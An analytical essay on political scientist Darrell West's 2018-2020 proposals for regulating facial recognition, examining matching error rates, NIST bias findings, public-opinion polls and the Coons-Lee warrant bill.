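# Darrell West on Regulating Facial Recognition Technology

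## Facial recognition in 2018 to 2020 and West's part in the debate

Between 2018 and 2020, the American political scientist Darrell West argued that governments should permit facial recognition and regulate its use. Facial recognition software compares a digital image of a face with stored images to confirm or find out who the person is. In his October 2019 Brookings paper, *10 actions that will protect people from facial recognition software*, West called it "the ultimate dual-use technology" because the same program can be used to find a missing person or for mass surveillance. He therefore sought conditions on its use, then called safeguards or guardrails, while others wanted a ban or a moratorium.

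From 2018 to 2020, West was a vice president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization that publishes policy proposals and holds public events, and directed its Governance Studies program. He was also the first director of its Center for Technology Innovation, where Nicol Turner Lee had succeeded him by August 2020. He later gave up the vice presidency and stayed on as a senior fellow. Before joining Brookings, he was a professor at Brown University and directed its Taubman Center for Public Policy, according to an interview in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

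### How the software decides that two faces match

A facial recognition system first uses detection software to scan the picture for regions that look like a face. The software crops these regions and usually rotates and rescales them so that the eyes are in a standard place. Dim light, a turned head or a blurry frame makes this step less accurate, which also reduces the accuracy of every later step.

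The system then turns the cropped face into a list of numbers, which engineers call a template. Many accounts from the period describe these numbers as measurements. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2018), a civil liberties group, described software that traces the distances between points on a face. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, mentioned the gap between the pupils and the edge of the jaw in Brookings' *Facial Recognition* (2018), the transcript of an event that West moderated.

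That description fits older programs better than the ones on sale in 2018. *What Is Facial Recognition?* (2020), an explainer from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, credits the large gains in accuracy to deep convolutional neural networks. These programs pass an image through many layers that pick out increasingly abstract patterns. Developers train such a network on a huge set of labeled photographs, adjusting it until photographs of the same person produce similar lists of numbers and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The developers don't choose what each number measures. What the network learns to tell apart depends heavily on whose faces are in the training photographs.

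Before anyone can search, an operator has to build a database by making a template from each photograph of a known person and storing it with the name. Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a primer on the subject, call this step enrollment. A new photograph goes through the same process, and the software scores its template against the stored ones. A common score treats the two lists, *a* and *b*, as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

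*s*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. Vendors often convert it to a percentage, which is easy to misread. A similarity of 90 percent does not mean there is a 90 percent chance that the pictures show the same person.

In the last step, the software reports a match if *s* is at or above a threshold *t*, which the vendor or the customer sets. A false match (or false positive) links two different people, and a missed match fails to link two pictures of the same person. Raising *t* reduces false matches but produces more missed ones, so no setting is right for every job. A missed match at an airport gate means a traveler spends a few minutes with an officer, while a false match in a police search can put an innocent person under suspicion.

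The number of comparisons matters as much as the threshold. Verification, as at an airport gate, is a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be. Identification is a one-to-many search, as when police look for a suspect's face in a database. If the software wrongly links two strangers at a rate *f*, a search of *N* strangers' photographs should produce about *f* × *N* false matches. At a rate of one in 100,000, an airport gate would wrongly admit one impostor in 100,000, but a search of 1.6 million photographs would turn up about 16 wrong people.

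According to ITIF, identification algorithms in 2019 were 100 times more accurate than in 2010, and the best ones in 2020 failed to rank the correct person first in only 0.1 percent of searches among 1.6 million people. That error rate covers only searches for people who are in the database. Police often search for someone who is not in it, and then every candidate on the list is wrong. Only the threshold or a careful officer can prevent a misidentification, and officers can disregard a low score. Algorithmic Justice League's *Facial Recognition Technology* cites the Florida case of Willie Allen Lynch, whom the software picked out from a cell phone photo. Prosecutors went ahead with the match despite its low confidence.

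### Why it became a public question in 2018

Researchers had been writing about machine recognition of faces since the 1960s. At the Brookings event, Smith asked "why now" and pointed to four developments that had come together: cameras had improved and spread almost everywhere, organizations had accumulated enormous numbers of photographs, machine learning had advanced, and cloud computing let customers rent the computing power they needed instead of buying the machines.

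Most people had never agreed to the use of their photographs for facial recognition. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, warned in *Facing the Future of Surveillance* (2019) that governments were amassing face databases on an unprecedented scale and could use them to identify everyone at a gathering. The Pew Research Center (2019) cited an investigation that found US law enforcement agencies were using state motor vehicle records to identify people without their consent, including people with no criminal record.

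Companies differed over whether to sell the software to police, as West described in *The role of corporations in addressing AI's ethical dilemmas* (2018). Amazon sold its product, Rekognition, to police agencies over the objections of some of its employees, and promised to cut off customers who abused it. The chief executive of Kairos, a smaller facial recognition firm, refused to work with government agencies at all. Smith had asked for public rules in July 2018. Brookings' *Why the government must help shape the future of AI* quotes him asking people to picture a future with "a database of everyone who attended a political rally".

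Two tests published in 2018 gave the worry about errors its numbers, and people have often misdescribed both.

In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ to test how well it classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. This kind of classification is face analysis, whereas facial recognition identifies whose face a picture shows. West blurred the two in his 2018 Brookings paper by repeating the claim that systems had "misidentified" darker-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time, when the errors were about gender, not identity. The study is still good evidence that developers had built and checked their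 products mostly on lighter faces. The Wilson Center's *Why Banning Facial Recognition is Not Enough* acknowledges criticism of the study's methods but credits it with raising the profile of the issue.

In the second test, which did concern recognition, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition in July 2018 to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software falsely matched 28 members. People of color made up about 20 percent of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the false matches. The ACLU had left the confidence threshold at Amazon's default of 80 percent, and Amazon objected that it advised police to set a much higher one. The objection is only partly fair, because a hurried customer will use the default.

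The test involved about 13.4 million comparisons, so its 28 false matches came to roughly two in a million, but they linked one member of Congress in 19 to a stranger's arrest photograph. When West raised the test with Smith that December, he said it had been run on minority members and had identified some as convicted felons. Smith interrupted to correct him, saying "Not convicted". West was also wrong about who was tested, since the ACLU had tested all of Congress.

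In December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these algorithms, published firmer evidence that facial recognition makes more errors for some groups than others. According to the Wilson Center's summary, NIST found the most false positives among West African, East African and East Asian people, though algorithms developed in China were an exception for East Asian faces. This exception suggests that the choice of training photographs contributes substantially to the problem. If a program gives pairs of strangers in one group higher similarity scores than pairs in another, using the same match threshold for everyone will produce more false matches in the first group.

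### What West published and moderated

West took up the subject repeatedly over about two years:

- 2018: his paper on corporate ethics, which asked for minimum accuracy standards before facial recognition goes into use in criminal justice.
- 23 to 27 September 2018: Brookings polled 2,000 adult internet users under his direction; it published the results on 8 October.
- 6 December 2018: he moderated the event with Brad Smith.
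- 31 October 2019: he published the ten-action paper, which he announced the same morning in Brookings' *Ways to Mitigate Artificial Intelligence Problems* (2019).
- 5 December 2019: he and Turner Lee questioned Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, about their facial recognition bill in Brookings' *How to Build Guardrails for Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).
- 17 July 2020: he discussed biased training data on the Lawfare podcast, which Brookings rebroadcast as Brookings' *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020).
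- 28 July 2020: Brookings released West and Allen's *Turning Point* (2020), a book on AI policy.
- 10 August 2020: he presented the book in Brookings' *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

West's papers are better evidence of what he believed than his questions as a moderator, since Brookings states that each publication gives the sole views of its author. His questions show what he thought worth asking. When he asked the two senators why they had not chosen a moratorium, he was raising other people's proposal, so the question doesn't show that he supported one. Some of his questions do match his papers. He asked Smith whether the law should require a minimum level of accuracy before widespread use, and he had already called for one in criminal justice, but the paper is the better source for that view. His remarks between questions are stronger evidence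 than the questions but weaker than the papers. For example, he commended the senators for thinking about guardrails, which suggests at least some sympathy.

The transcripts also contain errors. The one from August 2020 attributes a passage to John Allen, West's co-author, but the speaker was almost certainly West, because Allen's next line begins "Let me come in behind this as well". In the passage, West treated laws and regulations as the usual way to keep control of a technology. He also mentioned communities that had already banned facial recognition as a sign of public unease, but did not say whether he approved of the bans.

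Another reason for care is that Microsoft, which sold facial recognition and was also asking for regulation, helped fund the Brookings initiative that published the ten-action paper. Brookings says that donations did not influence the findings. West disclosed Microsoft's support to the audience when he introduced Smith.

West and Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, gave chapters of *Turning Point* to health care, education, transportation, e-commerce and defense, but none to facial recognition. The opening chapter, *What Is AI?* (West and Allen, 2020), treats it mainly as an example of bias. They argue that systems trained mostly on white faces learn to recognize white faces. They cite the NIST study's finding that algorithms misidentified African American and Asian American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones, and older adults up to 10 times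 more often than the middle-aged. They attribute the errors to historical data sets that do not reflect the present population. On the podcast, West made what he called the "obvious recommendation" to make the data more representative.

This diagnosis is reasonable, and the Chinese algorithms in the NIST study support it, but in the book West and Allen confuse the photographs that developers use for training with the database that police search. More varied training photographs should narrow the gap in errors, but adding more Black or Asian faces to a police database would not, and it would expose more people to a false match. West also went too far on the podcast when he said that the software was pretty accurate for white people "but not for non-White people". A ratio of 100 means little without the starting rate, since 100 times one in ten million is still only one in 100,000. Whether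 that is tolerable depends on how many faces the police search and what they do with the result.

Better data would not ease the worry about surveillance, because a more accurate program makes people easier to track. For this problem the opening chapter offers only general remedies for AI: regulation, legal liability, corporate self-policing and a public that demands "reasonable safeguards". At the August event West also described the book's proposal to require AI impact statements, modeled on environmental ones, for publicly financed systems that affect very large numbers of people. A national face database would presumably qualify, although he did not say so.

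After rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, investigators used facial recognition to identify people in photographs of the crowd. In Brookings' *Digital fingerprints are identifying Capitol rioters*, West quoted the head of Clearview, a facial recognition company, who said the company had indexed more than 3 billion photographs from the public internet. West thought the evidence was important for the coming trials, but he also wrote that the ease of identifying the rioters should concern peaceful people and speed up discussion of a national privacy law.

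## What the 2018 Brookings survey asked and found

In September 2018, a year before he published his ten proposals, West surveyed 2,000 adult internet users in the United States for Brookings, asking nine questions about facial recognition and public cameras. The survey ran on Google Surveys, an online platform that Google let Brookings use for free. Brookings says the donation did not influence the questions or the findings. The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender and region to match Census Bureau estimates of the country's internet users.

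### The answers

The first four questions each named a place and a purpose, and asked how favorable people were to using the software there.

| Setting and stated purpose | Unfavorable | Favorable | No opinion | Unfavorable, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail stores, to prevent theft | 50% | 27% | 23% | 65% |
| Airports, to establish your identity | 44% | 31% | 25% | 59% |
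| Stadiums, to protect people | 44% | 33% | 23% | 57% |
| Schools, to protect students | 38% | 41% | 21% | 48% |

Opponents held their view a little more firmly than supporters. In each setting, about two-thirds of opponents chose "very unfavorable" over "somewhat unfavorable", while about three-fifths of supporters chose "very favorable".

Half of the respondents wanted limits on police use of facial recognition software, 26 percent did not, and the rest were unsure. Forty-two percent thought the technology invaded their privacy, while 28 percent did not. Forty-nine percent opposed a government database of faces and 22 percent favored one, although police in some states were already searching driver's license photographs, which is close to having such a database. Respondents were less worried about ordinary video cameras in public places; 36 percent said the cameras made them feel calm,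 19 percent said nervous, and 45 percent gave no answer.

Asked how much the government should regulate facial recognition, 35 percent said "very much", 34 percent "somewhat" and 11 percent "not very much".

Forty-six percent of women viewed the use of facial recognition in stadiums unfavorably, compared with 40 percent of men. Young people were more likely than senior citizens to view the technology unfavorably in all four settings, and to want limits on police use of it (55 percent against 46). Brookings published no breakdown by race or party, which is a serious gap because much of the 2018 debate was about errors on darker-skinned faces.

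### How much the numbers can bear

For a random sample of 2,000 people, the usual 95 percent margin of error on a figure near 50 percent is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger. People aged 18 to 24 made up 6.3 percent of the sample but 13.9 percent of the internet users it was meant to represent, so each of them counted about 2.2 times. Weighting of this kind pushes the margin up slightly, to roughly 2.3 points. More important, Google Surveys did not draw its respondents at random from the population, and the formula assumes that it did.

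A better guide is a test that Brookings cites in the survey's defense. The Pew Research Center compared Google Surveys with its own telephone polls on 43 questions and found a median difference of about three points. That is a respectable result, but the two methods still differed by at least that much on about half of the questions. We can therefore learn very little from a gap of two or three points in West's survey, though the 12-point gap between stores and schools is more informative.

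The comparisons between groups are less reliable. The six-point gender gap is slightly larger than chance would readily produce with about 1,090 men and 910 women. Whether the age gap on police limits is real depends on whom Brookings counted as young, which it did not specify. If it meant people aged 18 to 24, the sample included only about 126 of them, and the nine-point difference from the oldest group could be due to chance. If it meant everyone under 35, the difference is probably real.

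About a quarter of respondents had no opinion about each setting. Leaving them out raises opposition from 50 to 65 percent in stores and from 38 to 48 percent in schools, where the split is then too close to even to call. Either way of counting is acceptable, but leaving them out assumes that they would eventually divide as everyone else did, which is a large assumption for a technology that many people had barely thought about. The order of the four settings is the same either way.

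The questions about stores, stadiums and schools each mentioned a benefit of facial recognition, and none of the four questions mentioned a drawback such as a false match or a record of where people go. This wording probably made the answers more favorable. It also makes the settings harder to compare, because the stated purpose changed along with the place. Respondents may have been more favorable to the technology's use in schools because of the place, or because the question mentioned protecting students.

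The regulation question was slanted the other way, toward regulation, because it had no "not at all" option. Someone who wanted no rules had to choose "not very much" or decline to answer. No question covered a ban or a moratorium, the two measures West's opponents soon proposed.

### How West and the ACLU of Massachusetts used the results

The title of the survey's write-up correctly tied the 50 percent figure to retail stores, but West dropped that qualification two months later when he introduced Brad Smith at the December 2018 event. According to the Brookings transcript, he told the audience that half of those polled opposed using the software and that supporters came to just 27 percent. Those figures were for stores, the least popular of the four settings. The simple average across all four was 44 percent unfavorable and 33 percent favorable, which is still negative but much less so.

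West used the survey better in his 2019 paper proposing ten actions, where he took the differences in results between settings as a sign that context matters. The data support that if "context" includes the purpose as well as the place.

The ACLU of Massachusetts cited the survey in support of its own campaign. Its blog, Privacy SOS, reported that an "overwhelming majority" of nearly 70 percent wanted regulation. The total is correct, but half of that majority had answered "somewhat", and the question offered no way to reject regulation outright. The group also correctly observed that the technology did not have majority support in any setting, although it did not face majority opposition in any setting either. The post gave figures for stores and airports but omitted those for schools.

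Its larger claim was that civil rights groups were acting in line with most Americans when they asked Amazon and other companies to stop selling the software to government agencies. The survey can't show that, because people who want the police to stop using facial recognition altogether and people who only want them to get a warrant first would both have said yes to "limits". None of the nine questions distinguishes between the two groups.

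### A rival poll on the same platform

In January 2019, ITIF's *Survey* (2019) reported that few Americans wanted the government to limit facial recognition, seemingly the opposite of what West had found. The Center for Data Innovation, a research institute affiliated with ITIF, had polled 3,151 adult internet users eleven weeks after West's survey.

The two polls are easy to compare because they differ mainly in their questions. Daniel Castro explained in *Survey*, the center's own account, that the center also ran its poll on Google Surveys, with Google donating the platform, and weighted the results by age, gender and region. People aged 18 to 24 made up an even smaller share of its sample than of West's. They were 3.4 percent of the sample and 12.6 percent of the target, so each counted about 3.7 times.

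Castro's poll asked whether the government should "strictly limit" the technology, and 26 percent agreed, 45 percent disagreed and 29 percent took neither side. The headline left out "strictly", much as West had left out "stores". FedScoop, a news site on government technology, noted that the poll did not explore what respondents took "strictly" to mean. The nearest equivalent in West's survey is the 35 percent who wanted the government to regulate "very much", which is not far from 26 percent. The two polls conflict only if the 26 percent is compared with West's figures for people who wanted any limits on police, or at least some regulation.

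Castro's next questions attached a price to the limits:

- If strict limits meant that stores could not use the technology against shoplifting, 24 percent supported them and 49 percent did not.
- If airports could not use it to speed up security lines, support was 20 percent and opposition 54.
- If the limits came at the expense of public safety, support was 18 percent and opposition 55.

These questions are as one-sided as West's four settings. They ask people to weigh the drawbacks of limits without mentioning the possible drawbacks of having none, and the last one assumes that limits would make the public less safe. *One in four Americans support strict government limits on facial recognition*, an article in the industry trade publication Biometric Update, noted that ITIF gets much of its funding from industry and described the questions as too broad to support specific conclusions.

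The most useful finding in Castro's poll is that support for police use of the software rose with its accuracy. If the software were correct 80 percent of the time, 39 percent of respondents would let police use it to help find suspects and 32 percent would not. At 90 percent accuracy the split was 47 to 25, and at 100 percent it was 59 to 16. This fits West's call for minimum standards. But 16 percent still objected to software that never made a mistake, so errors can't have been their reason. The accuracy figures are also ambiguous, since "correct 80 percent of the time" could refer to false matches, missed matches or both.

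In Route Fifty's *Survey*, a news report comparing the two polls, Castro drew on these answers to argue that states should support accuracy requirements and should not limit when police use the technology. His respondents had not endorsed his opposition to limits. On the plain question, 45 percent of them rejected *strict* limits, but they could still have supported milder ones.

In Castro's poll, women were less likely than men to support strict limits on facial recognition at the expense of public safety (14 percent against 23), but in West's they were more unfavorable toward the technology than men were. This difference is hard to explain, and the mention of safety can't be the whole reason because both questions included it.

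### Trust in the police and in other users

Pew had a stronger sample. Aaron Smith's *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement* (2019) reported on a survey of 4,272 adults from a panel that Pew had recruited at random by telephone and mail. Pew lent tablets to panelists without internet access, a group that West's and Castro's polls missed. The margin of error was 1.9 points.

Pew asked mainly about who would be using facial recognition. Fifty-six percent of adults trusted law enforcement agencies to use it responsibly, while 36 percent trusted technology companies and 18 percent trusted advertisers. Fifty-nine percent accepted police using it to assess threats in public spaces and 15 percent found that unacceptable, but more people rejected than accepted employers using it to track attendance. The public was almost evenly split on landlords using it to track who entered their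 buildings.

Pew also broke down its results by race and ethnicity, which Brookings had not done. Sixty-one percent of white adults trusted the police with the technology, compared with 56 percent of Hispanic adults and 43 percent of Black adults. The age gap was wider: 76 percent of people aged 65 and over accepted police use in public spaces, compared with 42 percent of those under 30. Pew's more reliable data are consistent with West's finding that young people were warier.

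In a later survey, the Pew Research Center found that more Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be a good idea than a bad one, but a majority did not think a match should be enough evidence for an arrest. Pew also reported that 28 percent of Black adults said police would *definitely* make more false arrests if they used the technology widely, compared with 11 percent of white adults.

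### Newer polls and why the figures vary

The best evidence of change over time is Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025), which compares answers to the same question in surveys of about 2,000 registered voters each in June 2019 and August 2025. Support for facial recognition in general rose from 42 to 48 percent. The gap between Republicans and Democrats doubled to 12 points, and 41 percent of voters still thought the personal information the technology captured was not secure.

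In the Morning Consult poll, voters' support for facial recognition depended on who would use it. Fewer than half supported it in general, but majorities approved of its use by airport security, police, banks and schools. Only 37 percent approved of its use by social media companies.

Support tends to be highest when a question names a benefit or a target. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* found that 64 percent of people in Britain supported, and 17 percent opposed, paying for 40 vans that would scan faces in town centers to find wanted criminals. Answers to questions about police conduct are less favorable. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans about law enforcement's use of technology, without singling out facial recognition, 39 percent rated law enforcement excellent or good at using it responsibly and 46 percent fair or poor. Pew's 56 percent can be consistent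 with that result, because most of that group trusted the police only "somewhat", and someone who trusts them somewhat could easily call their record fair.

Much of the apparent disagreement between these polls comes from people who would seem to take different sides depending on the question, although there are also real differences between the samples. For example, someone who thinks police should be able to search for a suspect's face if a judge approves would tell West that there should be limits on the police and that the government should regulate "somewhat". She would tell Castro that she disagreed with strict limits, Pew that she trusted the police somewhat, and Morning Consult that she supported the technology. Both the ACLU of Massachusetts and ITIF could count her on their side.

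The same thing happened in 2026 with license plate readers, cameras that record passing cars. They raise a similar worry about the police tracking people, though they don't identify faces. Police1's *Survey* (2026), from a news site for police officers, reported that 54 percent of respondents opposed the readers overall, but nearly 60 percent favored keeping existing programs. Many also said that more safeguards would increase their support. Later that month, Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) found that majorities opposed police use of cameras from Flock, a leading supplier, and would put privacy rights ahead of safety. News stories had recently described officers misusing the system, and 61 percent of Americans had heard about the cameras.

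## West's case for permitted use under safeguards

The polls suggest that many people would accept facial recognition under the right conditions. West set out his conditions as ten actions in an October 2019 Brookings paper. The actions cover the data that operators keep, what the public knows and agrees to, how accurate the software is, and who checks it. West did not say how long anyone could store an image, how accurate the software had to be, or which agency would enforce the rules, so legislators who agreed with all ten actions would still have to decide these details.

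### Storage, sharing and bystanders

West began with a retention limit. He worried that operators would collect video for one purpose and keep it for years, while others found new uses for it. He argued that an operator that needs footage because of an imminent danger has no reason to keep it once the danger has passed. He thought the right period would vary with the use, and did not specify one.

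The effect of a retention limit depends on its length. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement keeps each photograph for 15 years. Customs and Border Protection keeps photographs of US citizens for up to 12 hours and those of some noncitizens for up to 75 years. Both agencies already have limits, so a law that required one without specifying its length would change nothing at either agency.

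West also wrote only about video and images. The software recognizes people from their templates, so an operator could delete every photograph, keep the templates, and still identify everyone. A workable rule would have to cover the templates as well as the footage and images.

West offered federated learning as a technical aid, saying it "ensures that data never leaves the camera itself". This is mistaken, because federated learning is only a way of training a model. Each device learns from its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central computer, which combines them. The training images stay on the device, but the method does not determine where a camera sends footage once the software is in use. A city could train its software this way and still stream every face to a central server. To keep faces in the camera, engineers would have to run the matching there and load the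 list of wanted people onto it.

The second action, on sharing, responds to cases such as state motor vehicle departments selling license photographs to outside organizations. West wanted a "clear rationale" for each transfer. He did not say who would judge the rationale, and a company that wants to sell images will usually approve its own reasons. The rule is also looser than one he had raised with Brad Smith the previous December, when he asked whether an airport that collects facial images for security should be barred from sharing them for other purposes. Under the paper's rule, the airport could share them if it had a good enough reason.

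His sixth action concerns people whom cameras record by accident, such as bystanders filmed by an officer's body camera. West wanted police to blur or destroy their images once an investigation no longer needed them. People who happened to pass a crime scene would then not end up in a searchable archive. But an unsolved case can stay open for decades, and a bystander may turn out to be a witness who could clear the defendant. West left others to decide when an investigation ends and whether the defense should have a say before police delete anything.

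### Notice and opt-in

West wanted companies and agencies to post clear notices wherever they collect images of faces, so that people who object can stay away. This works for shoppers who can easily go to another store. It does much less for someone who has to enter a courthouse or catch a flight, and nothing for someone whose photograph a company copied from the internet, because there is no place to post a notice.

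West wanted customers to opt in before a store could use facial recognition to link their names to commercial profiles and send them advertisements. A posted sign would not be enough. For low-risk uses, he thought an opt-out might be enough, along with a right to have one's images removed.

Under an opt-in rule for advertising, a store's cameras must still scan every passing customer's face and compare it with the faces of those who have agreed. A law could allow this if it made the store immediately delete everyone else's templates, or it could require customers to identify themselves another way, such as with a phone app. West did not discuss this problem. His rule also depends on the store's stated purpose, and a store could use the same cameras to prevent theft without asking anyone.

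### How accurate is accurate enough?

West argued that the required accuracy should depend on how much an error would affect someone's life. He wanted very high accuracy in law enforcement, where a false match can lead to arrest, and high accuracy in hiring. He also called for "meaningful penalties" for companies whose products gave racially biased results.

As a warning, West cited a Cardiff University analysis that he said found thousands of false matches in Australia. He almost certainly meant the Cardiff researchers' evaluation of trials by South Wales Police, and may have confused South Wales with the Australian state of New South Wales. The mistake does not weaken his argument, because the police ran those trials on real crowds, which is the kind of evidence he wanted.

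A standard is also hard to set because software that rarely flags the wrong person can still produce mostly false alerts when it scans a crowd. Suppose police scan 50,000 people at a stadium, including 10 on a wanted list. If the software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the people not on the list and detects 90 percent of those on it, it will produce about 50 false alerts and 9 true ones. The vendor can truthfully advertise that the software clears 99.9 percent of visitors not on the list, even though about 85 percent of its alerts are wrong.

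In general, if *n* people pass the cameras and *w* of them are wanted, and the software has a detection rate *d* and a false match rate *f* per person scanned, the share of alerts that are correct is

*dw* / (*dw* + *f*(*n* − *w*))

Only *d* and *f* describe the software's performance, while the other values depend on who turns up. The table compares the stadium with two variations, one in which the police raise the match threshold and one in which they scan a much smaller group.

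| Scenario (10 wanted people in each) | True alerts | False alerts | Wanted people missed | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 people; 0.1% false matches, 90% detected | 9 | 50 | 1 | 15% |
| 50,000 people, higher threshold; 0.01% false matches, 70% detected | 7 | 5 | 3 | 58% |
| 500 people; 0.1% false matches, 90% detected | 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 95% |

A legislator could cap the false match rate, but the same cap allows 50 false alerts in a stadium and usually none or one in a small hall. Requiring most alerts to be correct would make the same product legal in one place and illegal in another. Neither rule covers what happens after an alert. Fifty false alerts may be tolerable if a trained officer compares the photographs before anyone approaches a visitor, but are intolerable if police detain people on an alert alone. West's principle that accuracy should match the stakes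 is a sensible start, but it addresses only the harm from one error, not the number of errors a large search will produce.

### What NIST has measured

Seven weeks after West's paper, NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study of demographic differences. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US arrest, visa, immigration and border files. The gaps of 10 to 100 times that West and Allen later cited were in false match rates; rates of missed matches usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3. In the arrest photographs, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and women had higher rates than men.

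West had written that the software is less accurate on darker skin. The results for false matches largely supported him, although East Asian people also had very high rates. Photograph quality affected the rate of missed matches. In arrest photographs, which police take with a standard setup, the algorithms missed white and Black people least often. In hurried border photographs, they generally missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often than others. These results strongly support West's tenth action, which calls for testing on representative data under field conditions. They also mean that a standard needs separate figures for each kind of error and each group. Such a standard would not be too strict to meet, because a few highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable group difference in false matches.

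The software has since become much better. In *Face Recognition*, a talk he gave in June, Grother (2026) described adding his own 2004 portrait to a database of portraits of 12 million other people and searching for it with ten recent algorithms. The photographs that returned it as the top match included one in full profile. He concluded that a search with a leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new image is unaltered and reasonably clear.

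Surveillance cameras often fail to meet the last condition. Grother showed that turning the head increases both missed and false matches. Very low resolution can also give two strangers a high similarity score. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2025 test sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security. Some systems built on older, nonproprietary methods detected the faces of 99.7 percent of lighter-skinned people but only about 76 percent of darker-skinned people in certain realistic conditions.

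False match rates also still differ between groups. For one algorithm at a fixed threshold, Grother reported a false match rate of about 1 in 24,000 between men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, and about 1 in 1,550 between men of the same age born in Ghana. A law that capped only the average rate would hide this gap. Better cameras wouldn't close it, because these errors occur even in pristine photographs, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*.

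The difference can grow when software searches many photographs. If it compares a man's photograph with each one in turn, a search of 10,000 photographs of men from his own country would produce about six false matches at the Ghanaian rate and fewer than one at the Polish rate.

West criticized tests on arrest photographs because people who have been arrested do not represent the population. That criticism is fair for software used in airports or shops, but arrest photographs are the right test images for police who search a database of them. Grother and colleagues advised each owner to measure its own algorithm on its own images. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, has asked Congress to have NIST test the algorithms that police actually buy, using surveillance images and larger databases, and simulate common investigations. This proposal is a version of West's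 tenth action that an agency could carry out.

### Who would check

West wanted outside assessors to give products "gold star" ratings, like the Energy Star labels on appliances. Energy Star labels are useful because a refrigerator uses roughly the same amount of electricity in any kitchen, but a facial recognition product that does well in a bright laboratory may do badly at a dark stadium entrance. A rating would therefore have to include the test conditions and the match threshold.

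West also called for technical standards on security and privacy, modeled on those for smartphones, whose makers had agreed on common rules for communications, security and interoperability. Security standards would help protect stored face data, but interoperability could work against his limits on sharing, since common formats make it easier for organizations to exchange that data.

His ninth action, certification, rests on the mistaken claim that NIST certifies products and tests them with public databases. NIST measures performance and publishes the results. According to Grother's description, its benchmarks are not a certification, and developers cannot see the test data. Many of the algorithms in the 2019 study were prototypes that customers could not necessarily buy, and companies choose whether to take part. West therefore assumed a federal certifier that did not exist, and Congress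 would have to create one or give NIST the job.

Later proposals fill some of these gaps. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended that NIST set acceptable error rates, with stricter ones for riskier uses. This is close to West's fourth action, which names no agency. In a Brookings article summarized in IAPP's *Op-ed*, Daniel Ho and three coauthors urged lawmakers to give regulators stronger powers to audit the software and to use government purchasing rules as leverage. Regulators already have some power without a special law. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts that they banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years after false matches.

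### Police searches and the warrant bill

Even a very strict accuracy standard would not cover one important kind of police search. Grother and colleagues explain that when investigators want leads, they can set the threshold to zero, and the software then returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whether or not the right person is in the database. The outcome depends on the person who reviews the candidates, and the evidence suggests that people vary widely at this task and often do it poorly. West asked for human checks in certification but did not require anyone to review a match before police act on it.

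West also did not propose a warrant rule, though Smith had suggested one at the December 2018 event. Smith wanted police to get a court order before using facial recognition to follow a particular person through public places, except in an emergency that risked death or serious injury. He relied on *Carpenter v. United States*, a June 2018 Supreme Court decision that required a warrant for records of where a cell phone had been, and argued that people's faces should have the same protection as their phones. When West asked how the rule would work, Smith said police already knew how to ask a court for a warrant, as they did for GPS trackers on cars.

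Two weeks after West's paper came out, Senators Coons and Lee introduced the Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, summarized its main terms:

- Federal officers would need a probable-cause warrant to use facial recognition for ongoing public surveillance of a person, which the bill defined as tracking for more than 72 hours.
- A warrant would last at most 30 days, and officers would have to minimize what they collected and kept about other people.
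- Officers could act without a warrant in urgent circumstances.
- Judges would report each application, and Congress would receive a summary.

The bill also required human review of the systems, according to BillTrack50 (2019), and had agencies work with NIST on testing their accuracy.

West commended the senators for thinking about guardrails and asked how they had chosen the time limits. The Brookings transcript shows that they had no firm basis for the limits. Coons called the numbers an opening position. Lee recalled a law professor who told him to draw every difficult line at seven, and joked that they had "just added a two". The courts had given them little guidance. The Supreme Court had ruled against 28 days of GPS tracking in one case and the collection of 127 days of phone records in another, but had not said at what point tracking becomes a search.

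The bill's 72-hour threshold left out much of what worried people. As the journalist Scott Shackford pointed out, officers could identify someone without a warrant as long as they did not then track that person. Police could therefore have identified everyone at an afternoon rally. When Nicol Turner Lee asked about protesters, Senator Lee replied that the warrant rule would remove the temptation to collect information on people at random, but this is true only of surveillance long enough to need a warrant. The bill also did not apply to state and local police.

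A warrant rule and West's retention limit would work better together than either alone. A warrant does not settle how long the police may keep what they collect, a gap that the Brookings Institution's *Highlights* of the event noted and that West's limit would help fill. A warrant rule would make police justify tracking a person before they start, which none of West's ten actions does.

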